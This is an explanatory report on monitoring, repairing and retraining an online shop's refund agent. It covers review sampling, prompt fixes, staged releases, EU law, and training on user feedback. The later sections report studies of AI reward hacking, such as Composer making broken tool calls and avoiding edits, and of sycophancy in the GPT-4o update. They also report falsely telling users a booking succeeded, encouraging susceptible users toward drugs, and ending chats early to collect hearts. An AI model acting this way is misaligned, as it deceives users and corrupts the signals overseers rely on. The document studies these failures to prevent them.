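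Refitting on too few reviews makes the threshold swing even when the true rate hasn't changed. If the true rate were 12% and clerks reviewed only 25 claims from the 90–95% band each month, the observed rate would fall below 8% in about 18% of months. The agent would get those claims back, then lose them again. With 200 reviews a month, the observed rate would fall below 8% in about 3% of months.

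Even 200 reviews leave the failure rates uncertain. With 24 failures, the middle band's true rate could be about 8–17%, and with 8 failures, the top band's could be about 2–8%. Combining several months of reviews would make the threshold steadier, but the shop would take longer to notice a real change. Misjudging a band near the limit costs little. Letting the agent act alone on claims that fail 9% of the time costs only $0.50 more per claim than reviewing them, so the shop can wait for clear evidence before moving a band.

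### How much autonomy users grant

Published data show how often people let agents act alone, but not whether doing so was justified given the risk. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions. Among users who had completed 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users.

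Anthropic interprets this as people shifting from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but people can intervene only when they notice a problem. The agent also stopped to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This suggests that the agent has some awareness of its own uncertainty, though the study didn't establish whether it stopped at the right moments.

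The longest periods of independent work, the top 0.1% of turns, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then declined somewhat. The typical turn lasted only about 45 seconds.

Anthropic also examined 998,481 tool calls by other companies' agents. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex. These figures are rough because Claude classified the calls and Anthropic couldn't see its customers' full systems. They are also weak evidence about refunds, since nearly half of the calls came from software engineering. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, which the refund agent does in every task.

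In August 2026, Anthropic reported that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests. It then began replacing manual approval with an automated check as the default for new sessions on most plans. Any later rise in autonomy will therefore partly reflect the new default, not just users' judgement of the risk.

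## How do findings become changes to prompts, permissions and policies?

An escalation threshold limits the damage from tasks the agent will probably get wrong. But when many tasks fail for the same reason, fixing the cause is cheaper than paying a clerk to catch each failure. An invented finding can illustrate the steps from a complaint to a confirmed repair.

### One finding, from complaint to cause

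A customer ordered shoes on May 1, received them on May 8 and asked to return them on June 4. The refund agent refused because more than 30 days had passed since the order. On the feedback form, the customer chose "Refused money I am owed" and wrote, "They only came on the 8th."

A clerk compares the trace with the shop's written policy, which allows 30 days from delivery. The request came on day 27, so the refusal was wrong. To see how common the fault is, the clerk checks the month's 600 reviews and finds ten similar refusals, nine among the flagged tasks and one among the unflagged. The clerk estimates from these that about 600 tasks a month have the fault, but half of that estimate comes from the one unflagged case. Since the clerk can describe the fault exactly, an engineer can search every trace for it. The agent refused 2,600 requests as too late that month, and 520 of them (20%) came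 within 30 days of delivery. If 5% of these customers clicked thumbs-down, the shop received feedback on only 26 of the 520 wrong refusals.

Microsoft's November 2026 account of improving agents on Foundry, its agent-building platform, lists three explanations to rule out before editing the agent: a failing tool, a new kind of customer request, or a change to the judge's instructions or threshold. None of these explains the late refusals, because the order lookup was working, the requests were ordinary, and the clerk confirmed the fault without using the judge.

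The team then classifies the finding. *AGENTOPS02-BP04 Maintain feedback control loops for continuous improvement*, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS) guidance for teams that build agents on its cloud, recommends sorting feedback by type (quality issue, capability gap, tool failure or behavioural misalignment), severity and affected component. Reports of dangerous actions and sudden drops in quality go straight to a person, while the rest wait for a batch review. AWS warns against putting everything in one queue because reviewers could miss a few serious user reports in a surge of automated alerts.

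Severity depends on how easily the harm can be undone as well as on the number of cases. Payments to a stranger's account happen only about ten times a month, but the shop may never recover the money, so a single case justifies switching off the feature that allows them. The late refusals are far more common but easier to undo, because the shop can still pay the customers. It owes them about $20,800 for the month, at an average of $40 each.

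Until the repair is finished, the cost rule for reviews requires clerks to check every late refusal before the customer sees it. A late refusal has a 20% chance of being wrong, so letting it through unchecked costs $8 on average, twice the $4 cost of a review. One engineer takes charge of the finding and is given a date for the repair. Without a named owner, the finding could easily join what AWS describes as a growing backlog of signals that never lead to changes.

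To find the cause, the engineer reruns 40 of the 520 failed tasks in a sandbox, a test copy of the shop's systems that moves no real money. With nothing changed, the agent wrongly refuses 33 of them. When the engineer makes the delivery date more prominent in the order record, the agent wrongly refuses 32. The prompt tells the agent to refuse returns "after 30 days", without saying when the 30 days begin. Changing this to "more than 30 days after delivery" reduces the wrong refusals to 2, so the wording was the main cause.

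### Matching the remedy to the cause

The same symptom could have had another cause. If the order lookup had returned the order date in a field labeled "delivered", the agent would have refused the same customers, and no rewording would have helped. The table gives an example of each common cause:

| Cause | Example | Clue | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | The agent has no information about the Christmas returns window | It applies the ordinary rule correctly | Add the rule to the documents the agent reads, and make someone responsible for keeping them current |
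| Ambiguous instruction | "After 30 days", with no starting point | A clearer sentence fixes most reruns | Rewrite the prompt |
| Faulty tool | The lookup returns the wrong date | The agent reasons correctly from bad data | Repair the tool, and have software check what it returns |
| Excess permission | The payment tool accepts any bank account | The agent takes an action that no normal refund needs | Restrict the tool to the original payment method |
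| Gap in the written policy | An order arrives in two parcels a week apart, and the policy doesn't say which delivery counts | Clerks disagree about the right answer too | Have the policy's owner decide, then update the prompt |
| Model weakness | The agent confuses two orders despite clear instructions and correct data | The failure survives the other repairs | Use a stronger model, add a check, or send such tasks to a clerk |

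Retraining the model on feedback is another possible remedy for a model weakness, but it is slower and has risks of its own.

A failure can have two causes. The agent may pay a stranger because it misread a message, but the mistake costs money because the payment tool's permissions allow the payment. Restricting the tool is the more dependable repair, since software enforces permissions, while a model can ignore a line in its prompt. Similarly, the shop could have the order lookup calculate the last day for returns so that the agent never has to count days. That would take weeks of work on an old order system, so the engineer changes the sentence first.

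### When the rule itself is wrong

Suppose another customer spent two weeks in hospital and asked for a refund on day 33. The agent refused, as the policy requires, but the clerk who reads the trace thinks the refusal was harsh. If the clerk marks the refusal as a failure, an engineer may try to repair an agent that followed the policy. The measured failure rate will also depend on each clerk's opinion of the policy. The clerk should grade the decision against the written rule and record the objection separately.

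| What the clerk finds | Verdict on the agent | Who makes the change |
|---|---|---|
| The policy is clear and the agent broke it | Fail | An engineer changes the prompt, tool or model |
| The agent followed the policy, but the result seems wrong | Pass, with a note | The policy's owner, such as the head of customer service, decides whether to change the rule |
| The policy doesn't cover the case | None until the owner decides | The policy's owner fills the gap, then an engineer updates the prompt |

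An engineer shouldn't settle the second or third case by editing the prompt. A line such as "be generous to customers who were ill" would change what the shop owes people without approval from anyone responsible for its budget or legal duties. It would also make the agent follow different rules from the clerks.

Anyone on duty should be able to reduce the agent's permissions, because the worst result is usually extra work for clerks. Only the person responsible for the losses should be able to expand them, and doing so takes more evidence. By the rule of three, the shop would need about 3,000 reviews without a serious failure to be reasonably confident that such failures affect fewer than 1 task in 1,000.

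When the owner changes a rule, the old version may remain in the prompt, the judge's instructions, the clerks' rubric or the regression tests. If the shop extends the returns period to 45 days but doesn't update the tests, the agent's correct answers will fail them, and an engineer may mistakenly change the agent's answer back to 30 days.

AI companies face the same choice between correcting a model and correcting its rules. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. In August 2025, the company reported that it had surveyed more than 1,000 people on how models should behave and compared their preferences with the document. They mostly agreed with it, and OpenAI revised some passages where they did not. This was active capture, and OpenAI itself decided which disagreements justified a change.

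### Testing the change before release

The team stores the shoe return as a regression test, with an invented customer in place of the real one. The test checks for a payment in the sandbox and does not use the agent's closing message, in line with Microsoft's advice on writing such cases.

A second test uses the same order but moves the request to June 8, day 31, when the agent must refuse. Without this test, an agent that paid every late request would pass. The team can also test a request on day 30 and a parcel that the courier delivered twice. Microsoft describes a simulation by Veris AI that expands production failures into families of realistic scenarios. The simulation tested a security agent, and Microsoft's account promotes both companies' products.

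Each test needs several runs because the agent can make different decisions on the same input. An agent that gets the shoe return wrong 20% of the time will pass a single run 80% of the time, but ten runs in a row only 11% of the time.

The engineer wrote the new sentence after studying 40 failed traces, so success on those 40 would prove little, and the team tests it on 100 others and on stored cases of every other kind. Suppose it corrects 96 of the 100 but also makes the agent start refunding final-sale goods, which the policy excludes. The average score could still rise, so Microsoft's requirements for a quality improvement include preserving scores in existing categories, passing every critical safety and business check, and staying within limits on cost and delay. The engineer adds a few words about final-sale goods and repeats the tests with 100 fresh traces.

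Microsoft's tool for turning traces into a dataset filters out repetitive messages and selects varied conversations. The result suits a test suite, which needs examples of many situations, but it is a poor basis for estimating the failure rate, because the filtering might reduce the 520 late refusals to a handful.

AWS's *AGENTREL05-BP02 Facilitate reliable adaptation through evaluation-driven improvement cycles* explains that these changes should be made offline because an agent that changes its own behaviour in response to live feedback can learn from noise, and a bad automatic update reaches every user at once. AWS recommends testing new prompts and settings against benchmarks before gradually releasing the best version. Anthropic has tightened its rules for prompt changes since a single instruction lowered Claude Code's coding quality in April.

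The Microsoft and AWS pages are sensible checklists that agree on the main steps, but both companies sell the software they describe, so their agreement is weak evidence that the process reduces failures. AWS says that quality "improves steadily" under its approach but gives no figures.

### Releasing in stages and checking the result

The shop first gives the new prompt to a random 10% of conversations for a week. Each conversation stays on one version, since a customer who switched midway could receive two different answers. In Microsoft's process, the team that runs the agent is responsible for this routing, along with the sandbox, the reviewed labels and the rules for release.

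The trial covers about 2,300 tasks, which at the old rate would include about 12 wrongful late refusals. The search finds one. Both versions ran during the same week, so a seasonal change in customers' requests can't explain the difference. The shop also decides beforehand what would stop the trial, such as a single payment to the wrong account.

After the full release, the team's monthly review almost certainly won't confirm the improvement. Removing nearly all of the 520 failures lowers the overall failure rate from 3.9% to about 3.4%, and the estimate from 600 stratified reviews is typically off by more than that difference. For an 80% chance of detecting the drop with simple random samples, clerks would have to review about 20,000 tasks before the change and another 20,000 after it. At five minutes per task, the reviews would take more than 3,300 hours.

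A fresh sample from the affected tasks needs far fewer reviews. Clerks read 100 randomly chosen late refusals and find that 2 are wrong, compared with about 20 before the change. The true rate could plausibly be from 0.2% to 7%. Even at 7%, letting a late refusal through unreviewed costs $2.80 on average, less than the $4 review, so the clerks can stop checking every one.

The clerks also read 100 refunds that the old prompt would have refused, because the new prompt may approve too many, and a sample of refusals can't reveal that. If 99 of the 100 follow the policy, the new sentence is preventing wrong refusals without causing many wrong refunds. The ordinary monthly sample continues, as it may catch a side effect that nobody thought to look for.

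AWS calls validation "the step most often skipped", probably because the engineer has moved on to another problem and complaints have stopped. But complaints may stop because the feedback form is broken. AWS therefore recommends monitoring the feedback loop itself, with alarms for a sudden drop in feedback collected or evaluations run.

The finding still isn't closed, because 520 customers are owed money. The search that measured the fault also lists their orders, so the shop can pay them without waiting for each one to complain. The shop should search earlier months too. It then closes the finding with a record of the original complaint, the cause, the two versions of the prompt and the results of both samples.

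### Should software rewrite the prompt?

In the example, a person found the ambiguous sentence and wrote a better one. An automatic prompt optimiser improves a prompt by trial and error. It scores the current prompt on a set of tasks, generates and scores alternatives, and keeps the best. Microsoft Foundry's optimiser can also vary the agent's skills, its tool descriptions and the model it uses.

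The main argument for automation is scale. When announcing its optimiser in June, Microsoft (2026) argued that one person can maintain one agent by hand, but that the work becomes a bottleneck for a team with ten agents. QCon AI's *Agents That Improve Over Time*, the summary of a conference talk on building the same product, calls hand-editing "untenable for a fleet". An optimiser can also test more wordings than an engineer would have the patience for, and repeat the search whenever a new model arrives, since a prompt written for one model may not suit the next.

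The first objection is that the optimiser can improve its score without reducing failures. Suppose the score is the number of tasks that the refund judge flags, and lower is better. Of the 10,000 tasks flagged each month, 7,000 are successes. A prompt that halved these false alarms, perhaps by making the agent's messages sound more formal, would cut flags by 35% without preventing any of the 3,900 failures. Preventing the 900 failures that the judge misses would not improve the score.

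A prompt can also win by chance. Suppose the optimiser tries 50 prompts on 100 test cases, and every prompt has the same true pass rate of 90%. If luck affects each score independently, the best of the 50 will typically pass about 96 cases, and the team would see a six-point improvement that doesn't exist. Microsoft's process guards against this by requiring the winner to pass a held-out regression suite, a set of tests the search never used. The protection weakens if the team keeps returning to the same suite until some candidate passes.

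An optimiser can also hide a fault in another part of the system. If the order lookup returned the wrong date, the optimiser might raise the score by telling the agent to allow 37 days. The team would then have a prompt that contradicts the policy and a tool that is still broken. Optimising the prompt can't fill gaps in the policy either, and may hide them in the same way.

Separating the decision to propose a change from the decision to release it resolves much of the disagreement. AWS favours automatic optimisation offline and opposes letting an agent modify itself in service. In Microsoft's process, people review the labels before the search begins, and an engineer reviews the winning candidate before release. Microsoft's documentation of the optimiser, in a copy from June, advised against using the preview version in production. The shop could reasonably use an optimiser to find better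 wordings, provided that clerks have confirmed the test answers, but the optimiser shouldn't be allowed to change permissions or the refund policy.

### How many firms release changes without a person?

Many firms are willing to go further and release changes on the strength of automated evaluation alone. In an August survey by VentureBeat, a technology news site, 56% of respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents said their organisations already allowed this for certain changes or planned to within a year, down from 75% in July (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*). VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) reports an earlier wave of the survey, and *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake are racing to cut* (2026), a summary by the consultancy Renascence, gives the size of the July sample.

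| Wave in 2026 | Sample | Allow or plan unreviewed changes | Had an agent pass tests, then fail customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 157 enterprises | About two-thirds | About half |
| July | 108 enterprises | 75% of those deploying agents | 49% |
| August | 140 respondents | 56% of those deploying agents | 61% of those that test before release |

In August, 32% of respondents at organisations with agents said their organisation already allowed some unreviewed changes, and 24% said it was working towards allowing them. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

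The fall from 75% to 56% is larger than chance would usually produce in random samples of this size, but these samples weren't random because each wave surveyed a separate group of VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part. The share of final purchasing decision-makers also rose, from 44% in July to 53% in August. Plumb checked whether this change explained the result and found a similar fall, from 88% to 61%, among decision-makers alone.

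Other differences between the groups could still affect the results. Use of OpenAI's evaluation tools apparently rose from 31% to 59% in the same month. Companies rarely adopt software that quickly, so the August respondents may have worked at different kinds of company. The June result also makes a steady decline doubtful, since two-thirds lies between the other two figures. The survey is better evidence that opinion among these firms is divided than that it has changed.

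The last column of the table is also hard to compare across months, because the August figure covers only organisations that test before release. Still, in every wave, about half or more of the respondents had seen a tested agent or AI feature fail in front of customers. That is a good reason to keep sampling live tasks after a change passes its tests. When asked which reliability investment would grow most over the next year, 30% of the August respondents chose human review and 21% chose automated evaluation.

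### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act will require monitoring of some AI systems after release. It divides the work between providers, who develop a system or put it into service under their own name, and deployers, who use it. An organisation that builds an agent for its own use can be both.

The European Commission's *Article 72*, an online copy of the provision as amended in July 2026, sets out the provider's duties. The deployer's duties are in the Commission's *Article 26*.

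| | Provider (Article 72) | Deployer (Article 26) |
|---|---|---|
| **Monitoring** | Actively and systematically collect, document and analyse data on performance throughout the system's lifetime | Monitor operation according to the provider's instructions |
| **Purpose** | Check that the system still meets the Act's requirements | Notice risks and pass relevant information to the provider |
| **Records** | Keep a monitoring plan in the technical documentation | Keep automatically generated logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise |
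| **People** | No specific rule in this article | Assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support they need |

A deployer that has reason to think the system presents a risk must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and stop using the system. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

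Article 72 doesn't prescribe a monitoring method. The data may come from deployers or other sources, and the monitoring should be proportionate to the technology and its risks. An organisation that only waited for complaints would struggle to show that its monitoring was active and systematic. But the article doesn't explicitly require a random sample or human review, so a provider could argue that automated analysis of logs is enough. The Commission must publish guidance, including a template for the monitoring plan, by September 2, 2027.

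These duties cover only high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first is certain products, or safety components of products, that already need outside approval under EU law. The second, according to *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, is systems used for listed purposes in eight sensitive areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and access to essential services. An online shop's refund agent probably falls outside both groups. A very similar agent that decided whether people qualify for public benefits would be covered, since the European Commission's *Essential Services* lists eligibility for essential public assistance as high-risk. The shop should also take advice before using an automated judge to rate its clerks, because the employment category includes managing workers.

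The July amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, these rules will apply to the sensitive areas from December 2, 2027, and to regulated products from August 2, 2028. Article 26 applies from the same dates.

Read literally, the duty to monitor in Article 72 already applies, but the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not. The European Union's amending regulation postpones three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which contain those classification rules and Article 26. Article 72 is in Chapter IX, and the Act became generally applicable on August 2, 2026. Providers will probably have little to comply with under Article 72 until the classification rules take effect.

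Systems already in use by the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. This exemption could be hard to apply to agents, whose prompts, tools and models may change every few weeks. Giving a benefits agent the power to reject claims without a clerk might count as a significant change, while replacing "after 30 days" with "more than 30 days after delivery" is unlikely to.

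## What happens when user feedback trains the model directly?

In the process described so far, a person reads the evidence before anyone changes the agent. A company can skip that step by turning users' reactions into a reward, a number that scores each output during training. A thumbs-up might count as +1 and a thumbs-down as −1. In reinforcement learning, the model repeatedly produces outputs and the training software makes the high-scoring ones more likely, so nobody has to read a trace or write a better prompt.

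User ratings are free and plentiful, and they come from people doing real tasks. Early experiments that trained small models on complaints in chat logs gave mixed results, but companies have since tried training on user feedback at a far larger scale.

### Coding tools trained on what developers accept

The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab, which suggests a developer's next edit. The developer accepts it by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the training with a simplified reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance that the developer accepts, the average reward for showing a suggestion is:

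0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so the model learns to show nothing when acceptance is less likely than that. The reward sets a threshold for acting, much as the costs of errors and reviews set the refund agent's escalation threshold.

The method needs reactions to the current version of the model, so Cursor released a new version of Tab and collected fresh data every 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. The version announced in September 2025 made 21% fewer suggestions, and developers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, developers accepted roughly as many suggestions as before and had fewer to dismiss. This is an improvement, but Cursor gave no figures on the quality of the accepted code.

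The signal can also be cruder than it sounds. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a similar open system that counts a suggestion as rejected if the developer doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds, even if the developer is still considering it.

In March 2026, Cursor described using the same approach for Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that, for coding agents, simulating the user is much harder than simulating the computer, so training on real use removes a source of error. Cursor can release a retrained version every five hours, after running automated tests for serious declines. In A/B tests, which compare versions on separate groups of users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.3% more often and users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied replies.

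Composer also learned to earn better scores without doing better work, which researchers call reward hacking. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to avoid negative scores by making a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail. Later, it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Engineers noticed it was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

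Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training increases the risk of reward hacking, but argue that real users are also more likely to catch it, so each attempt becomes a kind of bug report. This is plausible for code, because a developer can run it and see that it fails, but much less convincing for a refund agent, whose customers don't know the policy.

### A shopping agent trained on purchases and remarks

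Shopping is closer to the refund example. In *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) used logs from Jingyan, a shopping agent on the Chinese retail site JD.com, to train a small open model, Qwen3-8B, in two stages.

The first stage used 7,001 conversations that ended in a purchase, with about a tenth kept for testing. The model ranked the products found by a search. It received a reward of 1 if the product the customer bought came first, 0.63 if second, 0.5 if third, and so on down to tenth place. Answers in an invalid format scored −1.

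The second stage used customers' next replies. Another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, selected replies that pointed out a broken requirement, added a constraint the agent could have inferred, rejected the products without a reason, or compared them. It discarded changes of subject, leaving 8,249 examples. In training, one copy of the shopping model (the "student") answered the customer's original request. A second copy (the "teacher"), which was also given the customer's later reply, calculated how likely each word of that answer should have been. Training then moved the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. A reply such as "only ones that can be delivered today" could therefore correct an answer word by word, while a rating gives one score for the whole answer.

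| Training | Purchased product ranked first | Purchased product in top ten | Problems in remarks resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 61.0% | 54.7% |
| Purchases only | 41.1% | 85.7% | 56.8% |
| Remarks only | 27.8% | 59.6% | 60.1% |
| Purchases, then remarks | 42.1% | 89.1% | 60.2% |

Training on purchases mainly improved the ranking, while training on remarks mainly improved the answers. But all of these tests used stored logs, and no customers tried the trained model. A purchase also doesn't show whether the customer kept the product. About two-thirds of the remarks stated constraints that the agent could supposedly have inferred, but some of those customers may have been adding a detail.

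The last column is the weakest evidence, because DeepSeek-V3.2 both interpreted the remarks and graded the new answers. In one published example, a customer wanted an outfit delivered that day, and the original agent offered sets that would arrive the next day. The trained model recommended sets from some of the same brands and described them as available for 30-minute delivery. The judge marked the problem resolved. The example doesn't include the delivery data, so the claim may have been true, but a judge that rewards an answer for addressing a complaint could also reward a false promise.

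### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the best-known failure, ChatGPT's GPT-4o model became more sycophantic, pleasing users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on their own, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

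Before launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were mainly concerned about its tone and style. The hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test for it. OpenAI followed the good metrics rather than the testers' vague unease and launched the update.

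The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

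OpenAI then changed its launch process so that behaviour problems, such as deception or unreliability, can block a launch even when A/B tests look good. The company also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, offer some users an optional early trial, and publish known limitations with each update.

OpenAI captured feedback actively by designing the rating buttons, running a controlled comparison and asking experts to examine the outputs, but it misread the results. The ratings measured whether people approved of an answer soon after reading it, and OpenAI took that approval as a sign of quality. The expert testers judged the model by a different standard, and OpenAI gave their warning less weight than the favourable numbers.

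Lambert (2025) argues in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that AI researchers naturally trust measurements over gut feelings. The warning that OpenAI's model felt "slightly off" was weak evidence, and a company that withheld every model that felt odd to someone would rarely release one. But the warning was a good reason to look further. Reviewers could have read a random sample of conversations from the A/B test and checked whether the model agreed with claims it should have challenged.

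How much the ratings contributed is still uncertain. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report results from removing each change separately. Lambert suspects that the company trained a reward model, which predicts the rating an answer will receive, and that GPT-4o then learned to exploit the reward model's weaknesses.

### Why training on approval goes wrong

A model trained on approval learns whatever wins approval, which may or may not be good work. In the month of the late-refusal fault, the refund agent refused 2,600 requests as too late, and 2,080 of those refusals were correct. Earlier examples assumed that customers' ratings depended on whether the agent was right. Suppose instead that, whether or not the refusal is correct, 5% of these customers click thumbs-down when refused and 1% would click thumbs-up if paid. The average reward is then −0.05 for refusing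 and +0.01 for paying, so training favours paying, even on the 2,080 requests the agent was right to refuse.

If the agent learned to pay all 2,080, at an average of $40 each, the shop would receive 104 fewer negative ratings and 21 more positive ones. It would also lose $83,200 a month, and the agent's true failure rate would rise from 3.9% to about 6%.

More training on a flawed reward makes the problem worse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how a reward model learns people's preference for agreement, which the model being trained then amplifies. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), the number N represents the strength of the pressure towards the highest-scoring answers. For example, suppose 5% of a model's draft answers flatter the user and the reward always ranks those drafts highest. If the software picks the highest-scoring of N drafts, the chance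 of a flattering answer is 1 − 0.95ᴺ, which is 5% for one draft, 19% for four, 56% for 16 and 96% for 64.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a Meta model for entertaining conversation on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and reports several other ways in which ratings mislead. Users tended to give a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to a clarifying question, so a model that predicted ratings scored long answers higher than clarifying questions. Users also gave many ratings at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was saying goodbye and being especially nice. The ratio of positive to negative ratings varied by use, such as romantic role-play or making images, so the model could predict a rating from the type of use without assessing the answer.

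For these reasons, Nie and colleagues consider such predictions unsuitable as a direct reward. Their main reward came from trained annotators who compared answers, but it also failed with version 12. In 70.7% of comparisons, an unusually high share, a reward model based on user conversations scored that version's answer above the previous version's. In the live test, however, the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9%. Using paid annotators therefore doesn't remove the risk of training too hard on an imperfect score.

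Part of the problem may come from training on predicted user reactions instead of actual ones. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) compares the two approaches in live tests of a video recommendation system. Training on users' actual behaviour raised watch time by 0.61%, while training with a reward model raised it by 0.54%. But people can watch more without being better served, so this doesn't show that training on actual behaviour solves the problem.

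### From simulated users to real ones

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B, a small open model, on ratings from other language models playing the users.

In one task, the agent tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the agent admitted the error. The agent learned from these ratings to say that the booking had succeeded (the "false success" described earlier) or to talk the user out of the trip.

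In another task, simulated users discussed personal problems, such as a temptation to take drugs. Most rewarded sensible advice, but 2% rewarded encouragement. The model learned to recognise that minority from clues in their descriptions and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A team that looked only at average behaviour could easily miss this.

The experiment showed that ordinary training can produce such behaviour, but it did not measure how often this happens in products. The researchers told the simulated users how to react, and they wrote descriptions of the susceptible users that suggested gullibility or dependence.

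Later studies have confirmed parts of this with real people. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated system to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their values. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than usual. This suggests that some users reward answers that may be bad for them, although the study doesn't show that training on ratings caused those answers.

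A live test at Meta produced a milder form of reward hacking. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict when users would add a heart, or "Love" reaction, to a message from the Meta AI chatbot. They combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety, and gave it a different weight in each version:

| Weight on Love reactions | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
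|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | (baseline) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often gave hearts to friendly farewells, so the model began to end conversations too early. With the highest weight, it sometimes said goodbye in message after message. It also became more cheerful, and both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions.

This behaviour was irritating rather than dangerous, and the researchers could see it. Composer's needless questions were more like the booking agent's behaviour, since both models learned to avoid a step that might earn a bad score. But none of these later studies tested whether a live product singles out susceptible users, so the finding about the 2% still comes only from simulations.

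### When users distort ratings on purpose

Some people may also rate answers strategically to change how a model behaves. Williams and colleagues list this as one reason feedback can be unreliable, and Han and colleagues describe user feedback as occasionally adversarial. Han's team kept such examples in the training data and relied on the separate safety reward to limit their effect.

Organised users can have a large influence because so few others respond. The refund agent normally receives 1,156 ratings a month. If a group submitted 600 more, it would account for about a third of all ratings, but only 0.6% of all tasks and about the same share of a random review. Clerks would also judge those tasks by the refund policy, regardless of the group's ratings.

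### Which safeguards help?

The safest option is to use feedback to choose cases for review instead of using it to set the reward. Clerks would need about 16 hours to read the tasks behind an ordinary month's 195 negative ratings. If a customer complained about a correct refusal, the clerk would mark the refusal as a pass, so the complaint wouldn't train the agent to pay. The shop would still need to review random cases to find failures that customers don't report.

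Nie and colleagues compromised by using predicted ratings to help select training examples, but not as a direct reward. Engagement recovered in the three versions after version 12. The team had also changed its data and limited how hard it trained the model, so the recovery can't be credited to the compromise alone.

An automated filter is less reliable than the clerk. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking agent stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded but learned to steer users away from booking. Mixing in standard safety examples didn't help much with the users who had personal problems, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the training data.

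Separate quality measures work only if they cover the right problem. OpenAI had many tests, but none for sycophancy. Williams's team tested for sycophancy and toxicity, but their manipulative models often scored about the same as before training. Meta's version 12 is a more encouraging example. One reward model strongly preferred it, but another, based on internal testers' conversations, chose it only 43.7% of the time. A large disagreement between measures built from different data is a good reason to stop and read some outputs. The shop's check of newly approved refunds, described earlier, would also catch an agent that had learned to refund everyone.

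Waiting for outcomes addresses the cause more directly, since an agent can raise a customer's hopes but can't make a poor product meet their needs. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this in a simulated shop. They trained one chatbot on ratings given straight after the conversation and another on ratings given after the rater learned how the purchase turned out. Language models supplied the ratings and outcomes for training, then 200 people tried the finished chatbots:

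| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate, based on buyers choosing to return the product | 64% | 23% |

An ordinary satisfaction survey would have found almost no difference between the two. A reward based on purchases, like the one for JD.com's agent, would also have counted regretted purchases as successes. The study used ten invented shopping scenarios with answers written in advance, so the size of the effect may differ in a real shop.

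For the refund agent, later evidence such as a reopened ticket or a missing payment would help correct early ratings. But it would not reveal overpayments, so the outcome also has to include what happened to the shop.

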